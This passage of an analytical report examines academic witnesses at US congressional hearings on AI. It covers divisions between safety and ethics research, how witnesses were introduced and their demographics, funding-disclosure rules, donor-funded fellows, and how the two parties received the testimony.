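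Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank risks and, in the second study, to say which AI policies they supported. These questions are closer to a legislator's choice, but the article concentrates on the ratings. Rankings would better test whether the two concerns compete, because one item can rise only if another falls.

### How divided are the researchers?

Committees draw their academic witnesses from research fields that have little contact with each other. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured this separation by studying co-authorship. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers about AI safety or AI ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,874 were purely on safety, 2,959 were purely on ethics, and only 609 covered both.

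They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one field. They also traced chains of co-authors, in which each person has written a paper with the next. Chains of up to five links connected 16.9% of the possible pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. The gap is real but fairly modest on this measure.

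Roytburg and Miller also stress that a small elite holds the fields together, a finding that needs more caution. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains between the fields, but the figure was still 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled. Most of that dependence therefore comes from how scientists generally collaborate, with a few very well-connected people, and little from the split between safety and ethics. Co-authorship is also a narrow measure, since people can read and use each other's work without writing a paper together. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used vocabulary from both fields.

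Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score the papers in their sample for how seriously each engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two sets of concerns. They left out 19 of the 3,555 papers because they could not get the full text. Of the papers scored, 95.4% hardly did either. Among the other 163, 72 placed the two concerns side by side without connecting them much, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 attacked the other field's approach.

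Open hostility is rare in the research literature, appearing in less than 1% of papers. It was more common in ethics papers, at 1.48%, than in safety papers, at 0.34%. This fits the hearings, where the present-harms witnesses called the other concern a distraction. Ethics papers were also more likely never to mention the other side (75%, compared with 60% of safety papers).

These percentages depend on a difficult judgement. When the two researchers scored a sample of 272 papers, they agreed with the model only moderately at first, and better after reading its reasons and revising some of their own scores. A low score for engagement isn't always a failing, because someone who writes about noisy data in medical scans may have no reason to mention extinction or racial bias.

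The two studies help explain why witnesses on mixed panels seldom argued with each other. Scholars who rarely write together or discuss each other's work tend to arrive with separate evidence and proposals. Roytburg and Miller argue that, as a result, each field gives policymakers incomplete information. Neither study examined congressional testimony, though, and a committee could get much of the missing information by asking each witness about the other's subject.

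### What evidence from hearings would settle it?

Most of the hints from the hearings so far suggest that concern about catastrophic risk has not drawn much attention away from present harms. Among the principal hearings with academic witnesses since 2019, only those of July 2023 and September 2026 were mainly about loss of control. In the four months after Russell and Bengio testified, the same subcommittee heard from Woodrow Hartzog on binding rules, and other committees and subcommittees heard from Bender on automation and Vallor on democracy. Congress also failed to pass a moratorium on police use of facial recognition between 2019 and 2022, but academic witnesses hardly mentioned extinction in those years, so something else must explain that failure.

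None of this is conclusive, because ChatGPT brought AI far more attention in 2023 than it had received before. Perhaps committees would have given nearly all of that attention to present harms if nobody had warned them about catastrophe.

A proper test would begin by counting every AI hearing since 2019, including those without academics, and the minutes that members and witnesses spent on each concern. The number of minutes matters as well as the share. If a committee spends eight of its ten hours on AI discussing present harms one year, and eight of 20 the next, the share falls from 80% to 40% although the time spent on present harms is the same.

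Researchers could then compare committees. If time for present harms fell after a committee took up loss of control, but held steady in similar committees that did not, that would strongly support the view that the two concerns are rivals. If time for both rose together, the claim that one displaces the other would look weak. However, chairs choose their subjects, so a committee that turns to loss of control may already have been losing interest in discrimination.

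Studying the Hugging Face break-in would avoid that problem, because no committee chair chose when it would happen. Researchers could list the hearings on discrimination, privacy and automated decisions that committees were planning in July 2026, find out how many went ahead, and ask staff which ones they postponed and why. They could do the same for planned hearings on catastrophic risk after a sudden scandal over biased software, to see whether present harms ever displace them.

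To learn whether the same rules help with both dangers, researchers would have to check each duty the witnesses proposed against real cases of both kinds, such as a wrongful fraud accusation and an escaped AI agent. Hearing time alone would not show this. A duty that would have caught both cases would support the view that the two concerns are one problem. If most duties caught only one, Congress would need two sets of rules and enough time to write both.

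## Whose expertise counted?

Some academic witnesses had built modern AI, some had measured its failures, and others knew the law or had worked inside AI companies. Yoshua Bengio, one of the builders, received the most admiring of the chairs' recorded introductions. Joy Buolamwini's chairman introduced her only by her job title, but her committee was at least as receptive as Bengio's.

### How the chairs introduced them

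On 22 May 2019 Elijah Cummings introduced Buolamwini as the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, without mentioning MIT or her research. He gave only a name and a title for each of the five witnesses, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's printed record. Buolamwini supplied her own credentials, saying that she was based at MIT and that her studies had found some of the largest recorded racial and skin-type biases in commercial AI. Andrew Ferguson likewise told members that he had spent a decade studying how surveillance technology affects constitutional rights.

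Richard Blumenthal spent much longer introducing Bengio and Stuart Russell in July 2023. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record, he called the panel one of the most distinguished he had seen in about 12 years in Congress. He described Bengio as one of the "godfathers of AI" and said that repeating all his awards would probably take the rest of the afternoon. He listed two degrees for Russell, with their dates, as well as a named professorship and the research centres Russell directed. He also said Russell's publications and testimony had shaped regulation such as the European Union's AI Act.

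Two months earlier, Blumenthal had introduced Gary Marcus as a scientist, author and entrepreneur known for challenging the AI of the day, so a record of criticizing AI could also be a credential. Press accounts of the September 2026 hearing identify Paul Ohm as a Georgetown law professor but do not describe how Josh Hawley introduced him.

The setting explains much of the difference. Five witnesses and 31 members attended Cummings's hearing, compared with three witnesses and five senators at Blumenthal's. Bengio had also won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, while Buolamwini was still a doctoral researcher.

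Blumenthal thought the witnesses' credentials proved that their views of the dangers, including possible extinction, were "objective, fact-based", and he spoke of "experts who know firsthand the potential for harm". Bengio knew deep learning firsthand, but nobody had firsthand knowledge of an AI catastrophe. Before his own witnesses spoke, Cummings had cited evidence from a 2017 hearing that facial recognition misidentified women and minorities much more often than white men. He and the senior Republican, Jim Jordan, called the technology virtually unregulated, so Buolamwini did not have to persuade them.

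### Experience and legal training

For the insiders' hearing of September 2024, Tech Policy Press listed William Saunders as a former member of OpenAI's technical staff and Margaret Mitchell as a former Google researcher, although she worked at Hugging Face at the time. Their old jobs mattered more than their current ones. An insider can report things that no outside academic can see, such as the security weaknesses Saunders described, but outsiders have trouble checking these accounts.

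People could also be invited to testify because they had suffered harm. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2023) lists Jennifer DeStefano, described as the victim of a deepfake kidnapping and extortion scam, on the same panel as Aleksander Mądry of MIT.

Legal training became useful once members were asking who should pay for damage or which court should hear a claim. It was Ohm's main qualification in 2026. The House Judiciary Committee had called another law professor, Neil Richards of Washington University, in September 2025.

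In *Scientists in Congress*, Ban, Park and You analysed transcripts from 1997 to 2018 and found that members of both parties grandstanded more when they questioned witnesses from universities and think tanks. Republicans did so more than Democrats and engaged less with the analysis, especially when the witness came from a university. The study does not cover the main AI hearings, which began later.

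### Leach's study of the "Oversight of AI" hearings

Rachel Leach studied whose understanding of AI prevailed at the six hearings that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, then worked through 15 hours of testimony, marking passages of one to six lines and grouping them into themes. She identified three assumptions that industry witnesses often expressed and senators shared:

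- **AI will bring enormous benefits.** Sam Altman said that OpenAI hoped to help cure cancer but that its systems could not yet do so. At the next hearing Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" and left out the caveat.
- **AI is inevitable.** William Dally of the chip company Nvidia said that the genie was already out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image.
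- **American AI serves American values.** Leach calls this "AI nationalism". Rijul Gupta, who ran a company called DeepMedia, warned against copying China's state-led regulation, and Senator Chris Coons worried that China was building its ruling party's values into AI.

The point about the missing caveat is right. Her claim that senators took these ideas from industry witnesses is harder to support, because Booker and Coons both spoke at the first hearing, before Dally testified at the third and Gupta at the fifth. The senators might have heard the ideas from lobbyists beforehand, but they did not get them from that testimony.

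She also quotes Russell's estimate that general-purpose AI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion, as a sign that people outside industry also expected huge benefits. But Russell called that value a "huge magnet" pulling the field forward, so he may have been explaining why companies would keep developing it despite the danger.

Leach writes that 21 people testified, but also that industry representatives made up "ten of sixteen participants". Her appendix lists 21. Leaving out whole hearings cannot explain the difference of five, because each hearing had three or four witnesses. The following count uses her own labels.

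| Leach's classification | Witnesses | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Technology industry | Altman, Montgomery, Amodei, Dally, Smith, Ahmed, Colman, Gupta | 8 |
| Academia and technology industry | Marcus, Bengio | 2 |
| Academia | Russell, Hartzog, Jarvis | 3 |
| Academia, formerly technology industry | Toner | 1 |
| Academia, formerly civil society | Harris | 1 |
| AI ethics research and technology industry | Mitchell | 1 |
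| Formerly technology industry | Saunders | 1 |
| Media companies and trade associations | Coffey, LeGeyt, Lynch | 3 |
| Government | Scanlan | 1 |

On the narrowest count, eight of the 21 witnesses (38%) represented the technology industry. Adding the three with a mixed label makes 11 (52%), and adding Helen Toner and Saunders, who had left the industry, makes 13 (62%). David Evan Harris, who had worked at Meta, would be a 14th. Leach says that participants overwhelmingly represented the industry, but only the broadest counts come close to supporting this, and they include Bengio and Saunders, who had come to warn senators about what the industry was building.

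Seven of the 21 witnesses, or a third, have an academic label. Universities and think tanks together supplied only about 9% of witnesses at an average hearing up to 2018.

Leach is open about her critical starting point. She set out to trace industry influence, using theories about how powerful groups shape what other people think they want, and she describes AI models as machines that copy patterns and do not learn. A researcher who starts from these views will notice promises of progress more readily than evidence against them. For example, she writes that Blumenthal was unwilling to consider regulation that would slow AI or limit its makers' power, but in July 2023 he proposed licensing companies that develop high-risk AI, which could do both. At the same hearing, Hawley said he had no interest in the companies' profits and called control of AI by two or three corporations "the true nightmare".

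She coded the testimony alone, so the study doesn't show whether another reader would have marked the same passages. She quotes people expressing the assumptions, but she doesn't report how often each one appeared or how often anyone challenged it. The study is therefore better evidence that these assumptions were present in the testimony than that they dominated it.

### Sex, race and discipline

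There appears to be no published count of witnesses' sex or race across AI hearings, but there are figures for Congress more broadly. In *Gender Imbalance in Expert Testimony at U.S. Senate Hearings*, Pressman (2020) counted 9,072 witnesses at four Senate committees from 2003 to 2015. Women were 23.7% of them, and 49.8% of panels were all male. In the House, women were similarly less than a quarter of witnesses in 2014, according to the Sunlight Foundation's *Women make up more than half the U.S. population* (2014).

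The share of women among House committee witnesses later changed with party control. It was about 52% in 2021–22, under Democratic chairs, and 31% in the first eight months of 2023, after Republicans took over, according to the Office of Congresswoman Nikema Williams' *Democratic Women's Caucus Leaders Send Letter to Republican Committee Chairs* (2023). The letter was written by Democrats criticising Republicans, but research is consistent with it. Coil, Bruckner and colleagues studied 36,950 witnesses and found that women were more likely to testify when a committee had a female chair or a Democratic woman as staff director. Efforts to track witness diversity also helped.

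Data on race are much weaker. The House Office of Diversity and Inclusion's *2022 Witness Representation Year-End Report* (2023) surveyed 1,717 non-governmental witnesses, and 467 replied. Among those who replied, 61% were White, 15% Black, 7% Asian and 6% Hispanic. Only nine of the House Science Committee's 73 witnesses answered, and eight of the House Judiciary Committee's 133, so the survey provides little information about two committees that often deal with AI.

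The small count below groups academic witnesses by sex, based on the 15 principal hearings listed earlier. It counts each appearance separately, so Buolamwini appears twice. It leaves out Sarah Myers West, whose academic status is doubtful, and adds Margaret Hu, who testified in November 2023. It does not cover race, because names and photographs are a poor guide to how people identify themselves.

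| Hearings | Appearances by academics | Of which women |
|---|---|---|
| **All** | **25** | **9** |
| Mainly present harms | 17 | 8 |
| Mainly catastrophic risk or loss of control | 3 | 0 |
| Both, or another subject | 5 | 1 |
| 2019–2021 | 10 | 5 |
| 2023–2026 | 15 | 4 |

Women made 36% of the appearances, and nearly half of those at hearings on present harms. The academic witnesses at hearings on catastrophic risk were three men, Bengio, Russell and Ohm, so one more invitation could have changed the contrast a lot. Party control may also explain part of the pattern, since all the hearings from 2019 to 2021 were in a House run by Democrats and were about present harms.

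Counting everyone on the panel gives a lower share. Leach's six hearings and ten others held between March 2023 and June 2026 had 62 witness places, and women filled 16, or 26%. That is close to Pressman's figure for Senate panels in earlier years. Four of the 16 AI panels were all male, compared with half of Pressman's, and eight had exactly one woman. The ten extra hearings were not a random sample, so small differences mean little.

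Of the 25 academic appearances, eight were by computer scientists, seven by lawyers and five by researchers in technology policy. Psychology, economics, philosophy, psychiatry and mathematics had one each. Economists are usually much better represented. Maher, Seguin and colleagues (2020), in *Social scientists' testimony before Congress in the United States between 1946-2016*, found that economists testified more than four times as often as political scientists and more than ten times as often as sociologists. The researchers found only six witnesses from science and technology studies, the field that examines how technologies and societies shape each other. None of the 25 AI appearances was by a sociologist, although sociologists could tell Congress how a welfare office uses its software in practice.

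A wider mix of witnesses might give Congress more information to draw on. The Kogod School of Business' *Overlooked and Undervalued* reports a study that used a language model to compare more than 1,300 opening statements from tax hearings. Panels with more women and a wider range of occupations provided more varied information, though the study did not measure accuracy.

Academics of every kind may make up a smaller share of witnesses as AI becomes a familiar subject. Dye's *Academic Utilization and Issue Novelty* examined hearings from 1969 to 2021 and found that academics made up a larger share of witnesses when an issue was new. Dye argues that universities reward research on problems nobody in politics has noticed yet, while think tanks and agencies wait until there is demand. Some recent AI panels fit this pattern. A June 2026 House hearing on AI and cybersecurity had four witnesses,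 none of them university faculty, according to Hendrix's *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (2026).

### Did prestige favour warnings of catastrophe?

Critics can argue that prestige gave catastrophic-risk witnesses an unfair advantage. Computing's most famous prizes mostly reward people for making systems work, and no equally famous prize rewards finding out which families a benefits algorithm wrongly accuses. A chair who wants a distinguished panel will therefore tend to invite builders, and if the worried builders worry mostly about loss of control, that warning reaches Congress with the most authority. Leach cites a scholar named Schneider, who makes the related argument that industry gains undue influence when people believe only those who fully understand a technology can regulate it. Safiya Umoja Noble complained after the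 May 2023 hearing that computer science departments were getting the research money, which also fits the argument about prestige.

Senators could not rely on Turing Awards alone to decide whose forecasts to believe, because the winners disagreed. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 award with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton but has long dismissed their fears of human extinction.

People who build AI systems know things that bear directly on the danger, such as how developers train models, how little anyone can tell about a model's goals and how quickly capability grows with computing power. Russell and Bengio spoke as experts when they told senators about these matters. That expertise gave them no advantage in judging what a licensing system would cost or how governments would respond to a rogue system.

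Buolamwini's expertise was limited in the same way. She had measured error rates, but whether Congress should halt police use of facial recognition also depended on constitutional law and police practice, which Ferguson and Clare Garvie knew better.

Prestige was also divided between the two sides. Acemoglu, who testified about AI and work in 2023, won the Nobel prize in economics the following year. In September 2026, the main witnesses on loss of control came from small nonprofits and had won no famous prizes.

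Prestige probably matters most when listeners cannot check a claim. Researchers at IBM and Microsoft had repeated Buolamwini's audit and got similar results, so members of Congress did not have to take her word for it. In 2023 nobody could check a prediction that AI would escape human control in this way, and senators had to rely on the reputations of the people making it, but by September 2026 they could ask about a real incident.

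## What must witnesses disclose about funding, and what have critics made of it?

Academics who testify to the House must disclose federal grants, money from foreign governments and some of the positions they hold. They do not have to disclose money from private foundations or companies, or shares they own, and the Senate has no equivalent rule. Congressional disclosure forms therefore omit most of the money that critics of AI witnesses complain about.

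### The House rule

The "Truth in Testimony" rule covers witnesses who do not speak for a government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025), each of them must submit a CV and disclose:

- any federal grant or contract related to the hearing's subject that the witness, or an organisation the witness represents, received in the past 36 months, with its amount and source;
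- any related grant, contract or payment from a foreign government in the same period, with its amount and country;
- whether the witness is a fiduciary, such as a director, officer or adviser, of any organisation with an interest in the subject.

The Congressional Research Service explains that the rule is meant to help members evaluate a witness's views. But a committee may publish the disclosures as late as the day after the witness appears.

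At first the rule covered only federal money. The House added money from foreign governments in January 2015, according to the Investigative Reporting Workshop, a journalism centre at American University. The question about fiduciary positions came after Joy Buolamwini testified in 2019, although the title page of her May statement had already introduced her as founder of the Algorithmic Justice League.

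Witnesses have to interpret the questions themselves, and the form does not explain what counts as an interest. Charles Isbell, then dean of computing at Georgia Tech, answered "No" on fiduciary positions and "N/A" on both kinds of funding in his *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* (Isbell, 2022) before a House Science hearing about the risks of AI. A dean might reasonably wonder whether he is an officer of his university, and whether a university that does AI research has an interest in AI policy.

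The word "represents" is harder to interpret. Asad Ramzanali, who works on technology policy at Vanderbilt University, testified to a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee in June 2025. In *Witness Disclosure Requirement*, Ramzanali (2025) named "self" as the entity he represented, so he had to list only his own grants and not Vanderbilt's. This reading makes sense for a professor at a large university, whose other departments may have hundreds of unrelated grants, but it makes less sense for a witness from a small think tank that depends on one donor.

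The watchdog group POGO's *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?* called this kind of ambiguity an unintended loophole. In May 2019 four think-tank experts testified about China's influence in Europe. The Investigative Reporting Workshop found that three of the think tanks had received money from European countries with an apparent interest in the subject, but only two witnesses disclosed it. Many scholars say that donors do not shape their views. Joseph Sandler, a lawyer who specialises in foreign lobbying, told the Workshop that disclosure mattered even then, because Congress treats these scholars as neutral experts.

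Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican then in the House, tried to close the loophole in November 2021. Axios' *First look* (2021) reported that he wanted witnesses to list foreign government donors to the think tanks that employed them, even when they testified as individuals. His resolution would have barred testimony from any witness who knowingly hid such money, according to Legilist, but the House never agreed to it. The resolution would not have covered money from American foundations or companies either.

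No Senate-wide rule requires witnesses to disclose their funding, but committees can request similar information, and senators can ask about funding at the hearing. Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus gave their best-known testimony in the Senate, so the House form did not apply.

### One professor's form

Aleksander Mądry of MIT completed his *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* (Mądry, 2023) four days before the House Oversight subcommittee's hearing of 8 March 2023. He listed five federal grants worth $4.9 million in total and one grant from Singapore. He answered "N/A" on fiduciary positions.

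Mądry did not have to list a grant from Open Philanthropy. It recommended $1.43 million over three years for his work on adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems hard to fool with deliberately misleading input. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good with limited resources, and has spent heavily on catastrophic risk.

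| Source of money | Research | Amount | On the form? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency | Guaranteed robust AI | $3,657,619 | Yes |
| Open Philanthropy | Adversarial robustness | $1,430,000 | No, a private funder |
| Singapore | Testing models in synthetic environments | $775,000 | Yes |
| Air Force Research Laboratory | Explainable machine learning | $666,667 | Yes |
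| Air Force Research Laboratory | Tools for developing robust AI | $450,000 | Yes |
| National Science Foundation | Theory of deep learning | $100,000 | Yes |
| Air Force Research Laboratory | Trustworthy AI | $28,654 | Yes |

Mądry's form showed that 98% of his listed federal money came from the military, but it did not list what was probably his second-largest grant. Company money appeared only incidentally, in his job title, Cadence Design Systems Professor of Computing. Cadence makes chip-design software.

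His funding does not easily explain his testimony. He told Nancy Mace that a *Terminator* scenario did not worry him much, although he had a grant from a donor worried about catastrophe. His chair carried the company's name, but he urged Congress not to leave the future of AI to Big Tech, as MIT News reported in *MIT professor to Congress*. Later in 2023 he joined OpenAI to lead its work on catastrophic risks. Nothing suggests he was discussing the job in March, but the form had no question about future employment.

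### Donors and research on catastrophic risk

Russell's link to the same donor is larger and easier to find. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* records a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch the research centre he leads. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced the grant on its website that August. Open Philanthropy later recommended $17,000 for a publicity firm to promote his book *Human Compatible*, which is about the danger of losing control of AI.

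Russell had warned about superhuman AI in a newspaper article with Stephen Hawking and others in 2014, two years before the grant, so the donor chose someone who already agreed with it. But the money paid for a centre, staff and students, and the smaller grant helped his argument reach people who do not read computer science papers.

Dewey Murdick and Helen Toner both worked at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology when they testified. The center began in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, where Toner had previously worked. The two witnesses' messages still differed, with Murdick stressing the workforce and Toner stressing audits and transparency.

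A list of Open Philanthropy grants at MIT shows about $21.8 million for work on potential risks from advanced AI, including Mądry's grant. Most of the money went to research on AI trends and impacts, which includes ordinary economic questions. A donor's label can therefore make grant recipients look more alike than they are.

### Fellows in congressional offices

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen fellows working on AI policy in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators helping Chuck Schumer with AI legislation, each had one of the fellows. So did Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for the House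 Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee.

Critics told Politico that this was a conflict of interest. They feared that attention to long-term risks would divert Congress from rules that would constrain technology companies sooner. The arrangement was legal, because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay such salaries, and scientific societies had placed scientists in Congress for decades. But critics were troubled that one donor with firm views on AI was paying for so many of the people advising on it. The Chronicle of Philanthropy noted that the donor was also an early backer of OpenAI.

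Open Philanthropy had first run its own *Technology Policy Fellowship*, which offered training and a full salary for six or 12 months. Congressional offices were among the possible hosts. Open Philanthropy said the 2022 group cost $2,869,940. For comparison, Lazzaro reported that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying that year. However, lobbyists have to request meetings that fellows working in congressional offices may already attend.

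The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit founded with Open Philanthropy's help, became the main organisation placing these fellows. It had placed nine in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones by the time the Washington Examiner published *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Banks, by then a senator, had hosted one. During the fellow's time there, Banks's office worked on letters about chip sales to China, and Banks later introduced a bill on the subject. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill.

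Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, that it does not screen applicants for ideology, that its fellows and donors span the political spectrum, and that the host office decides what a fellow does. A person close to the institute told the newspaper that fellows held a wide range of views and that some were sceptical of effective altruism. The newspaper noted that some fellows had published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI. Tim Stretton of POGO still called it a conflict of interest for the AI industry to put staff in Congress who might write AI laws.

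Some of the money is hard to trace. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, compiled from tax filings, lists about $30 million in gifts from 2022 to 2024. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, gave $11.8 million of that. Another $17.4 million came through three organisations that manage donor-advised funds, which pass on money for donors whom the filings need not name. That $17.4 million may have come from many people or very few.

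The important question for academic testimony is whether fellows influence witness lists. Blumenthal's subcommittee invited Russell and Bengio in July 2023, and his office had a fellow by October, but Lazzaro does not connect the fellow to the invitations. Blumenthal had already questioned Sam Altman about superhuman AI in May, so he may not have needed a fellow to interest him in the subject, though a fellow could still have known which professors to call.

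### Company money and witnesses' own firms

Researchers who study present harms have faced a similar complaint, mostly about funding from technology companies. In the 2019 essay *The Invention of "Ethical AI"*, Rodrigo Ochigame, a former researcher at the MIT Media Lab, argued that companies had supported academic work on AI ethics partly to avoid legally binding restrictions. Buolamwini did her doctoral research at the same laboratory, which depends heavily on corporate members. But Ochigame's criticism fits her testimony poorly, because she asked Congress for a moratorium and a tax on technology companies.

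Company money is common throughout the field. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compares technology companies' support for research with the tobacco industry's. It reports that, among computer science faculty at four leading North American universities, more than half of the professors whose funding could be traced had received money from large technology companies. A committee would therefore have difficulty finding AI professors with no company ties, although these figures do not show that the money changed anyone's findings.

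Meredith Whittaker had a closer tie, since she still worked at Google when she testified in June 2019. She left the next month. Her testimony criticised the power of large technology companies, including Google, so her job is poor evidence of bias in the company's favour. Private foundations such as Ford and MacArthur have also paid for research on algorithmic discrimination, and the House form does not cover their money or Open Philanthropy's.

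A witness's own business can matter more than a grant, since its owner keeps the profits. Bengio co-founded Element AI, which the software company ServiceNow later bought. Marcus founded Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought in 2016, and co-founded the robotics company Robust.AI. He told senators in 2023 that he had founded AI companies. He had argued that AI needed methods beyond those behind chatbots, and a company built on other methods could gain if regulators slowed chatbots down. But he had made that argument for years as a scientist, and licensing could also burden a small AI company.

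Even in the House, members would have learned little about this from the form. A founder who has sold a company is no longer its director, and one who keeps only shares is not usually a fiduciary. A professor with $1 million in AI stock could therefore truthfully answer "No" to the question about fiduciary roles.

### Attacks from investors and officials

Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, wrote in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that AI safety experts, AI ethicists and AI risk researchers were "paid to be doomers". His accusation covers both groups of witnesses. The same argument applies to him, because his income depends partly on AI companies growing.

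Later attacks had more money and political power behind them. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would suit it. That year Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a network of political committees. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* described the network as part of a campaign against AI laws that included $100 million political committees and associated nonprofits.

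Sacks targeted a company, and the political committees were fighting legislation, so neither was mainly attacking professors. Their actions could still affect testimony if academics expected public criticism for supporting a bill. Super PACs, which are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, must name their donors, but associated nonprofits often do not have to. A House witness who had taken money from such a nonprofit would not have to disclose it.

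### What a funding link proves

A grant alone is weak evidence that a witness is lying. Stronger evidence would be a change of position soon after receiving the money, or testimony that contradicted the witness's own research in the donor's favour. Russell's record is evidence against lying, because his warnings came before the funding. It is fair to apply the same test to Buolamwini and Whittaker, who criticised companies that could have paid for their work.

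Funding has a clearer effect on what academics study. A professor with money for robustness research can hire students to do it, and will have more to tell Congress about the subject three years later. The source of the money can also discourage academics from applying, as Amazon's part in a federal programme on fairness did for Buolamwini.

Money could also change who gets invited without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 20 of 100 AI professors worry about extinction, and a donor sets up research centres for ten of them. Ten other professors, who don't share the worry, already run centres. If committee staff look for witnesses among the directors, half the candidates will worry about extinction, although only a fifth of the professors do. Each witness would be honest, but the panel would mislead members about opinion in the field. Company-funded centres could skew a panel in the same way.

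A broader disclosure form would help with part of this. The House could ask witnesses to list their largest research funders of any kind and any shares or jobs they hold in the industry. The Senate could adopt the same form. Professors would have more paperwork, and members might use an innocent grant to dismiss testimony they disliked. The form also wouldn't show whether a fellow had influenced the witness list, so congressional offices would have to publish who pays their fellows and whether those fellows help choose witnesses.

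## How did Republicans and Democrats receive each kind of testimony?

In 2019 members of both parties welcomed academics who criticised police use of facial recognition. Democrats worried mainly about unequal treatment and Republicans about government surveillance. By 2024 leading Republicans were attacking federal efforts against algorithmic discrimination, although at least one Republican chair had recently called bias a danger. Warnings of catastrophe have had supporters in both parties since 2023, but some powerful Republicans have dismissed them.

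### 2019: agreement for different reasons

Elijah Cummings, the Democratic chairman, opened the hearing of 22 May 2019 by recalling that he had walked among protesters in Baltimore in 2015, after Freddie Gray, a Black man, died of injuries he suffered in police custody. Cummings later learned that police had used facial recognition to find and arrest protesters, and he thought they had probably scanned him too. According to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's printed record, he said Congress needed to do more to protect free speech, privacy and equal protection under the law. William Lacy Clay, a Missouri Democrat, said he had fought for years to free wrongly convicted people and feared that careless use of the software would lead to more wrongful convictions.

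Jim Jordan, the senior Republican, began by saying that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had used a device that tricks mobile phones into revealing their location, and had targeted people for their political beliefs. He was also troubled that the FBI could search driver's licence photographs from some 18 states when no elected official had approved it. He asked whether Americans wanted someone like Peter Strzok, an FBI agent whom Republicans accused of bias against Donald Trump, to have that power. Michael Cloud, a Texas Republican, shared Jordan's worries about the IRS and FBI and also raised China's use of the technology against Muslims and Christians.

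The two parties' reasons overlapped. Jordan said more than once that the software's mistakes disproportionately affected African Americans. He also compared constant face scanning to Alabama's attempt in the 1950s to force the NAACP, a civil rights group, to hand over its membership list. Cummings pointed out that the government could monitor a rally for gun rights as easily as one against gun violence. Mark Meadows, a conservative from North Carolina, told the Democrats they had "hit the sweet spot that brings progressives and conservatives together".

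Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was less hopeful. According to IAPP's *Bipartisan lawmakers look to ban facial recognition in absence of rules*, she said after the hearing that opposition to regulation was also bipartisan, because technology companies had captured members of both parties. At the hearing she had linked face scanning to *Roe v. Wade*, then the leading Supreme Court decision on abortion, arguing that the principle that kept legislators out of her womb should keep Facebook off people's faces. Few Republicans could have accepted that argument. Glenn Grothman, the next Republican to speak, asked about China.

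By January 2020 members were arguing within their own parties. Carolyn Maloney, the new Democratic chair, went through NIST's findings on false matches, group by group, with an agency official. Gerry Connolly then warned his fellow Democrats not to rely on such errors, because the technology would improve. "So, what will we say when it becomes 95 percent accurate?" he asked, according to the printed House record. Grothman thanked him and said that accurate systems worried him more, because a government could put them to evil uses.

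Rashida Tlaib, a Detroit Democrat, rejected both the technology and the idea of improving it. She said that Congress should not fix products for profit-making companies, and that Meadows was right.

The Republicans disagreed about police use of facial recognition. Clay Higgins of Louisiana, a former officer, praised the Detroit police chief's success with it and wanted to let officers use it to find suspects. He and Jordan opposed tracking free Americans through live video. Kelly Armstrong of North Dakota wanted courts to exclude evidence when police broke the rules, since he thought regulations would otherwise mean little at trial. He also wanted to know how many innocent people the police had stopped in the cases they presented as successes.

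### Discrimination and the "woke AI" complaint

The 2019 agreement concerned the FBI and the police, so a Republican who distrusted federal power could support the academics without giving a federal agency more power. By contrast, the usual remedy for biased hiring or lending software puts new federal duties on private companies. Many Republicans oppose such duties regardless of the harm.

Some Republicans also complained of "woke AI", by which they meant that developers build left-wing views about race and sex into AI systems, often in the name of preventing bias. This complaint gained force in February 2024, when Google's Gemini drew America's founding fathers and Nazi-era German soldiers as people of various races, and Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people. Researchers such as Joy Buolamwini use "bias" to mean that a system works worse for some groups, while Republicans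 who complain of woke AI often mean that attempts to correct such differences have distorted the system.

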